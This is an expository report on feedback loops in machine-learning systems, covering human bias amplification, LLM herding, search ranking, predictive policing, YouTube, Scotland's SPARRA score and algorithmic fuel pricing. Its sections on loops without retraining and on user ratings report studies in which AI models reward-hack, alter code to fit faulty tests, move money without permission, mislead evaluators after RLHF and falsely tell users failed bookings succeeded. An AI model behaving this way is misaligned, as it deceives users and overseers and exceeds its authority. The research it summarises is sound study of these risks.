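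The test is more reliable on longer text. If watermarking raises the share of ones from 50 to 60 per cent, a passage with 100 digits would typically have 60 ones. About 3 per cent of unwatermarked passages of that length have at least that many by chance, which would mean millions of false alarms in a large crawl. With 1,000 digits, the excess is more than six standard deviations, too large to be plausibly due to chance. Editing weakens the signal, and the test detects only text from systems whose watermarking rule the developer knows.

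Watermarks can also reveal whether a model was trained on watermarked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned models on watermarked text and found traces of the watermark in those models. With access to a model's parameters, they could detect the training with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5 per cent of the training text carried the watermark. A developer who suspects that a model was trained on its own outputs can use this test to check, but the test does not identify which documents to remove.

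Detecting model-written text that has no watermark requires a classifier, and early classifiers were poor. OpenAI reported in January 2023 that its classifier caught 26 per cent of model-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. It withdrew the tool six months later. At those rates, removing every flagged page from a corpus of 900 human pages and 100 model-written ones would delete 81 human pages and 26 model-written ones, leaving 74 model-written pages in the corpus. Newer classifiers perform much better on unedited text, but their error rates depend on the language, the model and the amount of human editing. *SynthSentry* (2026) instead looks for synthetic text in whole corpora, using the loss of rare patterns as one of its signals.

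The simplest safeguard is a dated snapshot of text. Text collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains little chatbot output, though it contains machine translations, which are a particular problem for Wikipedias in small languages. Shumailov and colleagues argue that access to such data gives early developers an advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading laboratories have already collected it. A snapshot lacks facts and words that appeared later, so developers still need a way to select recent human text.

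Estimates of how much web text is model-written depend heavily on what they count. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a classifier on 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. The model-written share of new articles reached about half in November 2024 and then levelled off. Graphite reported that the classifier wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of human articles and missed 0.6 per cent of model-written ones. Correcting for those rates lowers an observed 50 per cent to about 48 per cent. Graphite measured the miss rate only on articles it generated with GPT-4o, so the classifier may miss more text that other models wrote or that people have edited.

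A reasonable estimate is therefore that about half of new English articles in early 2025 were AI-generated. This estimate does not apply to the whole web, which includes decades of older pages, forums and other languages. It also does not apply to training corpora, because developers discard much of what they collect and add synthetic text on purpose.

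## Experiments in which the loop runs through people or a live environment

People read much of the model-written text in training datasets before it gets there, and what they read can change how they later write, judge and rate. To test such a hidden loop in full, researchers have to measure how people respond to a model and then train or evaluate a model on that response. Few experiments do both, and most measure one or two links of the loop and assume the rest.

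### People who pick up a model's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, trained a model on slightly biased human answers and then had other people work with it. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers gave "more sad" as its answer for 65 per cent of new groups, half of which were also more sad.

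The classifier amplified the bias because participants' answers were noisy, with only 63 per cent correct. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every group as sad. A classifier that can't distinguish two kinds of case makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common label, as in the example of the photo tagger with nurses and doctors.

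Fifty new participants then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change their minds. The important measure is the first answer, which they gave before seeing the classifier's response to that group. On average, the share of "sad" first answers rose from 49.9 per cent before they met the classifier to 56.3 per cent afterwards, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. Glickman and Sharot repeated this with human answers in place of the classifier's, and also with false labels:

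| Source of the answers shown | Source participants believed in | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "Sad" first answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| People | People | 11.3% | No significant rise |
| AI | People | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |

Believing that the answers came from an AI made people defer to them about two to three times as often, whoever had produced them. What people learned over time depended on both this belief and the answers themselves. The human answers had a bias of about 5 points, compared with the classifier's 15, so the first two rows do not compare equally biased partners. The human answers still shifted people's judgement when labelled as an AI's.

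One pass through this loop increased the bias from 3 points to an average of 6, and to 11 by the last block. Taken at face value, that is a loop gain between 2 and 4. But nobody trained a second classifier on the shifted answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing. It could not grow at that rate for long, because a bias in this task cannot exceed 50 points.

An accurate AI had the opposite effect. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and worked in turn with three algorithms that Glickman and Sharot had programmed to be accurate, noisy or biased. With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased one overestimated by 25 points on average, and after 30 rounds with it, people's own bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, that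 bias averaged 5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

Glickman and Sharot also used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants saw these images for 1.5 seconds at a time. Before and after, they picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and genders. They chose white men 32 per cent of the time before seeing the images and 38 per cent after, while a control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. This experiment is closer to everyday use than the one with sad faces, but all the tasks took place online, with paid participants and nothing at stake beyond a small bonus. Glickman and Sharot did not measure how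 long the effect lasted.

### Later experiments on advice and bias

People can keep the bias they acquire from an AI after its help ends. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments with 616 participants, who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, first with advice from an AI that made systematic mistakes and then alone. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time reduced the carried-over bias more than telling them it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning about errors also helped. However, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone throughout.

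A hospital that withholds AI advice on some cases to get labels free of the model's influence could still record the AI's bias if the same doctors had used the AI on other cases. The experiment used simple pictures and people playing the part of clinicians, so it is stronger evidence that this effect can occur than of how large it would be in a hospital.

Bias also spreads more easily in one direction than the other. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), participants chose character traits that fitted photographs of strangers. At first, they tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women. They then repeated the task with new faces and recommendations they believed came from an AI. Stereotypical recommendations strengthened the tendency, and recommendations that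 went against the stereotype reversed it.

In a replication with 191 people, participants' choices reflected 46 per cent of the bias in the stereotypical recommendations, but only 29 per cent in the opposite ones. If a model later trained on such choices, the loop gain would be higher for errors that agree with what people already think. Allan and colleagues tested only how recommendations influence people, and they wrote the recommendations in advance. In two further experiments, the language model GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short descriptions, with similar results.

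Hiring is a more realistic setting for the same link. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, and names and memberships signalled their race. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that people working with a moderately biased system in hiring experiments copied its racial preferences almost exactly. The paper also argues that such decisions flow back into the data for the next model. That step is plausible, but the University of Washington team did not test it, because they simulated the AI's advice and had no model to retrain.

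### Estimating where a human loop would settle

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) comes closer to following a human loop over several rounds. The researchers gave 1,408 people ten knapsack problems each, in which the solver picks the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Participants saw suggestions from models of varying quality. The researchers knew how good every answer was because a computer can find the best solution.

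The experiment measured how well people did with models of different quality. If each new model learns people's answers perfectly, the process settles at about 92 per cent of the maximum value, where people neither improve the model's suggestions nor make them worse. If each round closed half of the gap to 92, a model that starts at 80 per cent would be followed by models at 86, 89 and 90.5, and a model that starts at 98 would be followed by worse ones, at 95 and 93.5.

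The loop can therefore improve a weak model, which the experiments with deliberately biased advice could not show. It stopped short of the optimum partly because people sometimes submitted answers worse than the model's suggestion, even though comparing the two was easy. Paying them for better answers made no difference. Sühr and colleagues point out that a company often can't observe true quality. If it treats doctors' diagnoses as correct, for example, a model that copies their mistakes scores well, and the company can't tell whether quality is steadily falling or rising.

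### Loops that form without retraining

A language model can be part of a feedback loop even if its parameters never change, as long as its earlier outputs affect its later inputs. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues described two ways this happens, which they call output refinement and policy refinement.

In output refinement, the model repeatedly revises a piece of text in response to feedback. For example, an agent assigned to raise engagement on Twitter writes a post, sees how it does, reads its earlier posts and writes a new version. In one experiment, both engagement and toxicity rose from round to round, although nobody had asked for toxic posts. Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a separate study of a similar loop, that the model and its feedback loop were real but the audience was simulated.

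In policy refinement, feedback changes which actions the model takes. For example, an agent that gets an insufficient-funds error when paying a bill may move money from another account without the owner's permission. Alexander Pan's team tested this by inserting errors into emulated software tools, and agents committed more violations as they worked around the errors. The researchers chose the errors and another language model emulated the tools, so the results don't show how often real agents would meet such errors.

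A fixed test dataset misses both processes because the model's answer to one item has no effect on the next. If each rewrite makes a post 10 per cent more toxic, a test of a single rewrite shows a small change, but ten rewrites make the post 2.6 times as toxic. A fixed set of payment requests also lacks the error messages that the agent's own first attempt would have triggered. Alexander Pan's team recommends running more rounds of feedback, simulating more kinds of loop and adding unusual events.

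Jane Pan's team had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays over five rounds while a second copy of the model scored each version and suggested changes. Human readers scored the essays separately using the same criteria. The judge's scores rose well above the readers' scores, which fell in the last round. A third copy scored each essay without the preceding conversation, and its scores were close to the readers'. The gap therefore came from the repeated exchange, not simply from using a model as a judge.

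The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. When both saw the same history, their scores diverged from the readers'. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. The wider problem persists in more recent models. *COBALT* (2026) gave language models faulty test results for their code and found that even the latest models often changed the code to fit those results.

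### Many agents reading the same counts

Loops without retraining can also run through a population of agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs and could see how often others had downloaded them. In the new version, each agent was a language model with an invented personality. It chose four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent chose. The counts work much like the balls in the police urn because an early lead attracts further choices.

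For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 16 populations of agents that saw counts and one that did not. Without counts, random halves of the population recommended nearly the same mix of songs. With counts, populations built from the same model ended up with different hits. For all 13 models, when the songs were also listed in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later success better than the songs' appeal in the population without counts. Testing a model alone would have shown stable preferences but not these effects of displaying popularity.

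The human participants in Music Lab herded less than the models. In 15 of 16 groups, their later choices moved back towards the songs they would have preferred independently, while the models' choices did not consistently do so. On average, visible counts moved the models' recommendations about nine times as far from their independent choices as they had moved people's, and four times as far when the list was ordered by popularity.

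The comparison with humans is rough, because people listened to music and downloaded it, whereas the models read lyrics and made recommendations. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the ordered list, so newer models may do better. The feedback in this experiment was real, since every count came from earlier agents. The setting was simpler than many real ones, because each population used copies of one model and the agents could not exchange messages.

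### A learner rewarded for changing its own data

A system can score better at predicting clicks by learning what its users like, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigate which training methods lead a learner to change its users in this way. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in the data that the learner itself causes. The incentive to cause such a shift can exist without affecting the learner, for instance if the learner is trained only on the immediate result of each action.

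Their test is a small game in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Each round, it cooperates or defects. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers train the learner only on the current round's reward, so it should defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test, because it has learned to give up reward now to improve its own future situation.

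Learners passed the test under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often failed the test by learning to cooperate. Each learner's own updates were still based on only one round ahead, but habitual cooperators started each round in the better position that their last move had created, so they scored well and were copied. Q-learning, a simple method without a population, also failed in three of five runs.

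In a second test, the learner predicted two random numbers that both average zero. Zero is the best guess for each, but guessing above 0.5 for the second number stops the first from varying in the next round. That increases the error now but makes the next task easier. Population-based training again made such guesses more likely.

To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment after every round, so that a different learner benefited from each cooperative move. This worked in both tests, except in some small populations that still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news site, where population-based training had produced more accurate predictions along with faster changes in users' interests and in who used the site.

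In all of these experiments, the researchers varied the training method and programmed the environment's response, including how the news site's users changed. The results are therefore not evidence about real readers, but they do show that a team can create a new incentive by changing the training method, even if it keeps the same measure of success. A company that runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks applies a similar kind of selection, even if each recommender was trained to predict only the next click.

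### Training on users' ratings

Chatbot developers can train on user ratings, which rewards whatever people rate highly, and that is not always the better answer. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering or overly agreeable answers increased users' trust in a chatbot and their preference for it, but made them less willing to repair conflicts with other people.

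Training a model on human approval can also make people worse at judging its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model towards answers that people prefer. They gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to check each answer. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 per cent on a question-answering task and 18.3 per cent on a programming task. If a developer used these evaluators' verdicts for the next round of training, that training would reward the persuasive mistakes.

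*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) ran the whole loop, but with simulated users. A language model talked to the users, trained on their positive or negative ratings and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways of getting good ratings, such as claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The users couldn't see the failure, so they rated the conversation highly.

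In one setting, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward harmful advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from details about their character and gave harmful advice mainly to them. If the model fails in every conversation with those users and in no others, the overall failure rate is 2 per cent, and a random check of 50 conversations has a 36 per cent chance of finding no failures. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model in this case.

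Adding safety training data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, filtering replaced the model's false claims of success with attempts to talk users out of booking. Williams and colleagues had to assume how people would rate each answer, so the 2 per cent share of vulnerable users is an assumption of their experiment, not an estimate of the share among real users.

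More engagement does not always bring more harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, on the choices of a simulated audience. In the version of Qwen whose social media posts gained the most engagement, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The same method also made Llama's posts more popular, but its disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. This supports using the simulated audience to predict which pitches people prefer, but the comparisons did not cover social media posts.

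Meta's test with its own chatbot is the closest of these experiments to normal deployment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. They then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions, which differed only in how heavily hearts were weighted in training.

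The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more hearts than the version trained with no weight on them. At the usual rate, that is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Strong training on hearts could also produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", an early sign of the problem that became public with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025. Because Han and colleagues assigned users at random, they could attribute the extra hearts to the change in training. They did not report training another version on the new reactions, so the test covers one pass through the loop and does not show whether the effect would grow with further passes.

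## Measurements on deployed systems

Meta could test its chatbot on real users because it controlled the training and the random assignment. Researchers outside a company rarely control either, so field studies usually measure only one link of a loop. A model's output changes what people do, their behaviour changes the records, and the records change the next model. The loop gain is the product of these three effects, so a strong effect at one link doesn't show that the whole loop is strong. For example, effects of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 give a gain of 0.2.

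### Arrests in a Los Angeles policing trial

The field trial that Brantingham and colleagues analysed ran in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm behind PredPol and a crime analyst separately selected 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, as likely sites of burglary, car theft or theft from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it, and patrolled the boxes when they had time to spare.

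| | Days with the analyst's map | Days with the algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black or Latino share of those arrests | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black or Latino share of arrests inside the boxes | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes inside the boxes | 9.9 | 8.9 |

These totals cover Black, Latino and white people and adjust for the smaller number of algorithm days in one division. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled with the algorithm's map, but the algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as many crimes.

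The result inside the boxes is imprecise because it depends on few arrests. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests in the boxes, Black people made up 70 per cent of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76 per cent in the algorithm's. If the arrests were independent of each other, the counts are compatible with the share in the algorithm's boxes being anywhere from about 4 percentage points lower to about 17 points higher.

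The trial also can't reveal a bias that both maps share. Suppose police records exaggerate crime in Black neighbourhoods, and both the analyst and the algorithm rely on them. Both maps would send officers to the same neighbourhoods, and the trial would find no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether the arrests were biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The algorithm learned from reported crimes, not arrests, but Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* argues that training on victims' reports does not seem to make such tools less biased.

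The model's data included reported crime but not arrests, so a change in reported crime could feed back into its predictions, while the extra arrests could not. Reported crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps, at the average amount of patrol time, and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps, though the trial was too small to establish that the algorithm did better. If the patrols deterred those crimes, acting on the model's predictions partly prevented them from coming true.

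The evidence for that deterrent effect is mixed. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the 2015 paper that reported the trial's effect on crime had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol. Two of them, Brantingham and Mohler, also wrote the analysis of arrests. R Street adds that RAND's randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

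For a later audit, Gizmodo found more than seven million PredPol predictions from 2018 to 2021 on the open web, and The Markup (2021) analysed those for 38 cities and counties. The predictions fell disproportionately on lower-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The audit covered far more places than the Los Angeles trial, but it measured only the link from crime records to predictions. Residents of those neighbourhoods may have reported more crime from the start, in which case the same pattern would appear without feedback. To attribute the pattern to a feedback loop, the auditors would have needed to know where officers went and how the records changed afterwards.

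### YouTube recommendations and viewers' own choices

Counting clicks on recommendations overstates how much a recommender changes what people do. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates from simple counts put recommenders' share of a site's activity at roughly 10 to 30 per cent, but some of that activity might have happened without them.

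*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) estimated this difference with bots, programs that watched videos from logged-in accounts. The study used the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of them from the group that watched the most far-right news. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

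The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos, on average, than the bots that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points, so 30 of them widened it by 0.06 to 0.09. On this scale, 0 is neutral, and the paper's charts of average scores run from −0.24 to 0.24.

This result is compatible with earlier audits, in which bots that blindly followed YouTube's recommendations saw ideologically biased videos. If a far-right viewer's own choices are more partisan than the recommendations, biased recommendations can still make that person's viewing more moderate. An audit can't detect this effect without a record of the person's own choices.

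To measure how quickly recommendations respond to a change in viewing, another set of bots watched 30 or 120 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations had practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, regardless of the earlier history's length. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history. A sidebar that adjusts this fast would soon stop reflecting a few accidental clicks, but it would also respond quickly to someone whose viewing was becoming more extreme.

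The study could miss hidden loops because the real viewers built up their histories while YouTube was recommending videos to them. If the recommender had shifted someone's tastes years earlier, this design would count the result as the person's own preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube made substantial changes to its algorithm.

Adjusting for popularity can hide a loop in a similar way. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, a bot audit, found that the app's recommendations were skewed towards Republican videos. To check whether popularity explained the skew, the researchers modelled what TikTok would have recommended based only on measures such as plays, likes and followers. This is a sensible test for other causes, but videos get plays and likes partly because TikTok recommended them earlier,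 so the adjustment may remove some of the feedback effect.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether recommendations change opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of these, participants watched an assigned video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. Two of the four videos on each list took the same political side as the one just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version.

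The site contained a small feedback loop, because each choice determined the next list. Someone choosing at random from slanted lists has a 75 per cent chance of being on the starting side after the first choice, and chances of 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1 per cent after the next three. The excess over 50 per cent halves with each choice, a loop gain of 0.5, and averages about 12 points over the four choices. In the experiments, the slanted lists raised the share of videos that participants chose from their own side by 12 points among conservatives and 6 points among liberals.

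Opinions hardly moved, although Liu and colleagues could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the three experiments, the slanted lists made conservatives' opinions 0.03 points more conservative, and moved moderates' opinions by 0.05 points if their first video was conservative. The other comparisons of policy opinions showed no significant effect. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the experiments can't show what months of viewing would do. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges towards balanced news changed what those users watched, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

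These effects look small beside those in the simulations, where users became steadily more alike and recommendations concentrated on popular items. The gap arises partly because the studies measured different things. A recommender that draws far-right viewers towards moderate videos makes them less partisan but also more like everyone else. The simulated film recommender similarly moved women's profiles towards the average user's. The YouTube bots' results are therefore compatible with the kind of narrowing seen in the simulations.

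The simulations also retrained their models 20 to 90 times on choices that earlier versions had influenced. Liu and colleagues used a fixed network of recommendations, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not follow YouTube's model through retraining. Simulated users got items only from the recommender, whereas real viewers also follow links from other sites and subscribe to channels. Companies also change their recommenders, as YouTube did in 2019, which can interrupt a loop long before 90 rounds of retraining. The field results are good evidence against rapid, widespread radicalisation by YouTube's recent recommender, but much weaker evidence about slow changes in taste.

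### Performative power in web search

A search engine can influence its users simply by changing the order of results. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure of such influence. A firm's performative power is the largest average change that it could cause in its users' data:

performative power = maximum over actions f of the average over users u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

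Here z(u) is user u's data under the current system, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and E denotes the expected value. An investigator chooses which data to compare, such as the minutes each viewer spends on a certain type of video. The sensitivity ε in performative prediction limits how much the data can change per unit change in the model's parameters, while performative power measures the total change the firm could cause. Performative power is a maximum over the firm's possible actions, so the measured effect of any single action gives a lower bound.

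Performative power helps to separate learning from steering. A firm learns when it fits a model more closely to existing data, and it steers when its model changes people's behaviour in a direction the firm prefers. Suppose a video site's current model has an error of 0.25. A new model would have an error of 0.20 on the existing data, but 0.15 after users had reacted to it. Learning accounts for the fall from 0.25 to 0.20, and steering for the fall from 0.20 to 0.15. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering. In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero.

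Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower bound on Google's power to steer what users click. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before showing them. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for users to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99 per cent of them on Google. Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks when it kept its place, 24 per cent when the extension swapped it with the second result, and 16 per cent when it swapped it with the third.

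| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the top result lost |
|---|---|
| Swap with the second result | 44% |
| Swap with the third result | 63% |
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add advertisements and a shopping box | 44% |
| Add a shopping box and swap with the second result | 53% |
| Add advertisements and a shopping box, and swap with the second result | 66% |

The last four rows apply only to searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box. These searches made up 3.2 per cent of the data, so the rows' figures are less certain. The extension could not add anything to a page, so the team estimated the effect of boxes and advertisements by hiding them.

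The experiment helps check an assumption in the recommender simulations. Chaney and colleagues reduced the appeal of the second item on a list to 57 per cent of its full value, and that of the third to 42 per cent. On Google, the top result kept 56 per cent of its clicks when moved to second place and 37 per cent when moved to third. The simulated users' preference for the top of the list does not look exaggerated, although appeal is not the same as a share of clicks, and people may search differently from how they browse recommendations.

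Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tested were close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked these results purely by clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with, and the clicks would appear to confirm that order. Google's original top result attracted more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there, so clicks still contained some information about quality. Search engineers have known about this position bias for decades and have methods to correct for it. An experiment on users' screens cannot measure how much of the bias remains in Google's own training.

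The participants were personal contacts of the researchers, not a random sample of Google's users. But the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain, in the case that led to its 2017 fine against Google for favouring its own shopping service. The experiment also assumes that rearranging one search does not affect how people behave in the next. This is reasonable for small changes, but it excludes slower effects, such as users losing trust in the search engine. The Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because larger changes made the results noticeably worse.

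### Replacing Scotland's emergency-admission score

SPARRA, short for Scottish Patients At Risk of Re-admission and Admission, predicts who will need emergency hospital care in the next 12 months. Scotland has used it since 2006. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use them to decide who needs extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13. Researchers trained version 4 on data from 2013 to 2018, when doctors were already acting on version 3.

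Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) recognised in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* that simply replacing version 3 of the tool with version 4 would be the naive updating that Liley and other colleagues had analysed in 2021. If version 3 put a patient's risk of emergency admission at 40 per cent and the doctor's extra help cut it to 25 per cent, version 4 would learn the lower figure, and doctors who relied on it might withdraw the help.

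Doctors could in theory act on each score in turn, but Liley and colleagues considered this impractical and proposed giving them the higher of the two. In the example, doctors would still see 40. They would also see 40 if version 3 had been wrong and the risk under ordinary care was 25 per cent, so some patients would get help they did not need. The team found that using the higher score slightly reduced AUC and calibration, but accepted this to avoid underestimating anyone's risk.

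Taking the highest score from any version is a reasonable precaution for one update but would become a problem if the team repeated it. The result could never be lower than an earlier version's score, so old overestimates would remain indefinitely. The method also requires Public Health Scotland to keep calculating the old score.

The loop also affects the comparison between versions. Version 4 had an AUC of 0.799, against 0.781 for version 3. But when version 3 correctly flagged a patient and a doctor prevented the admission, that patient counted as a false alarm in the test data. Version 4 could learn from such cases, so part of its small advantage may reflect admissions that version 3 helped prevent. Measuring how much would require data from patients whose doctors had no score.

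Public Health Scotland has limited the loop by rarely retraining. It kept the version 3 model fixed for about a decade while updating each patient's inputs, and planned to use version 4 in the same way. Liley and colleagues tested this approach by fitting a model in 2014 and using it to predict admissions up to 2018. Its accuracy did not fall significantly. A fixed model can't learn from its own effects, but those effects can still change its inputs. The time since a patient's last emergency admission was among the most important inputs to version 4, so when a doctor prevents an admission, the patient's later scores can be lower.

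The SPARRA team identified the problem by reasoning about how doctors use the score. They could not measure it because version 3 was available across Scotland, which left no comparable patients unaffected by it. The Toronto chart review by Colacci and colleagues came closer to a measurement, but it had no comparison group of similar patients for whom the hospital had withheld the alert.

### Petrol stations whose prices react to each other

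Pricing software can form a hidden loop between competitors. One petrol station's program changes its price, a rival's program responds, and the response affects the sales from which the first program learns. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied this in Germany in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Such software became widely available to petrol stations there in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed price records, but they had no list of which stations used the software.

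They inferred adoption from sudden changes in stations' behaviour. For each station, they looked for the week when a measure such as the number of daily price changes shifted most sharply. A single shift could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures shifted within four weeks of each other. Most of these shifts occurred in mid-2017, which supports the method.

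Stations that buy pricing software may also differ from others in ways that affect their profits, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations, and that decision should not depend on any one station's manager. The estimate therefore relies on differences in adoption between brands. It would be wrong if the brands that promoted the software made other changes at the same time that raised margins.

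The method changed between Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft and the final version, which Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise:

| | 2020 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Measures used to infer adoption | Number of daily price changes, their average size, speed of response to rivals | Number of daily price changes, speed of response to rivals, response to oil prices, response to local weather |
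| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in adopters' margins | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise in margins where every station in a small market adopted | About 38% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The estimated number of adopters depends on the choice of measures, but the result for small markets is more stable. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by an estimated 3.2 cents per litre when both did. The draft found no significant effect on average margins at stations without a local competitor, which suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, not just by predicting demand better.

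The programs could learn this from their own data. For example, two stations might each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents, earning €80. One then cuts its price by a cent. If the rival is slow to react, the cheaper station might sell 1,300 litres at a margin of 7 cents and earn €91, so its program learns that price cuts raise profit. If the rival's program matches the cut immediately, the station still sells 1,000 litres and earns only €70. Its program then learns to avoid price cuts, and both stations keep their prices high without any agreement between their owners.

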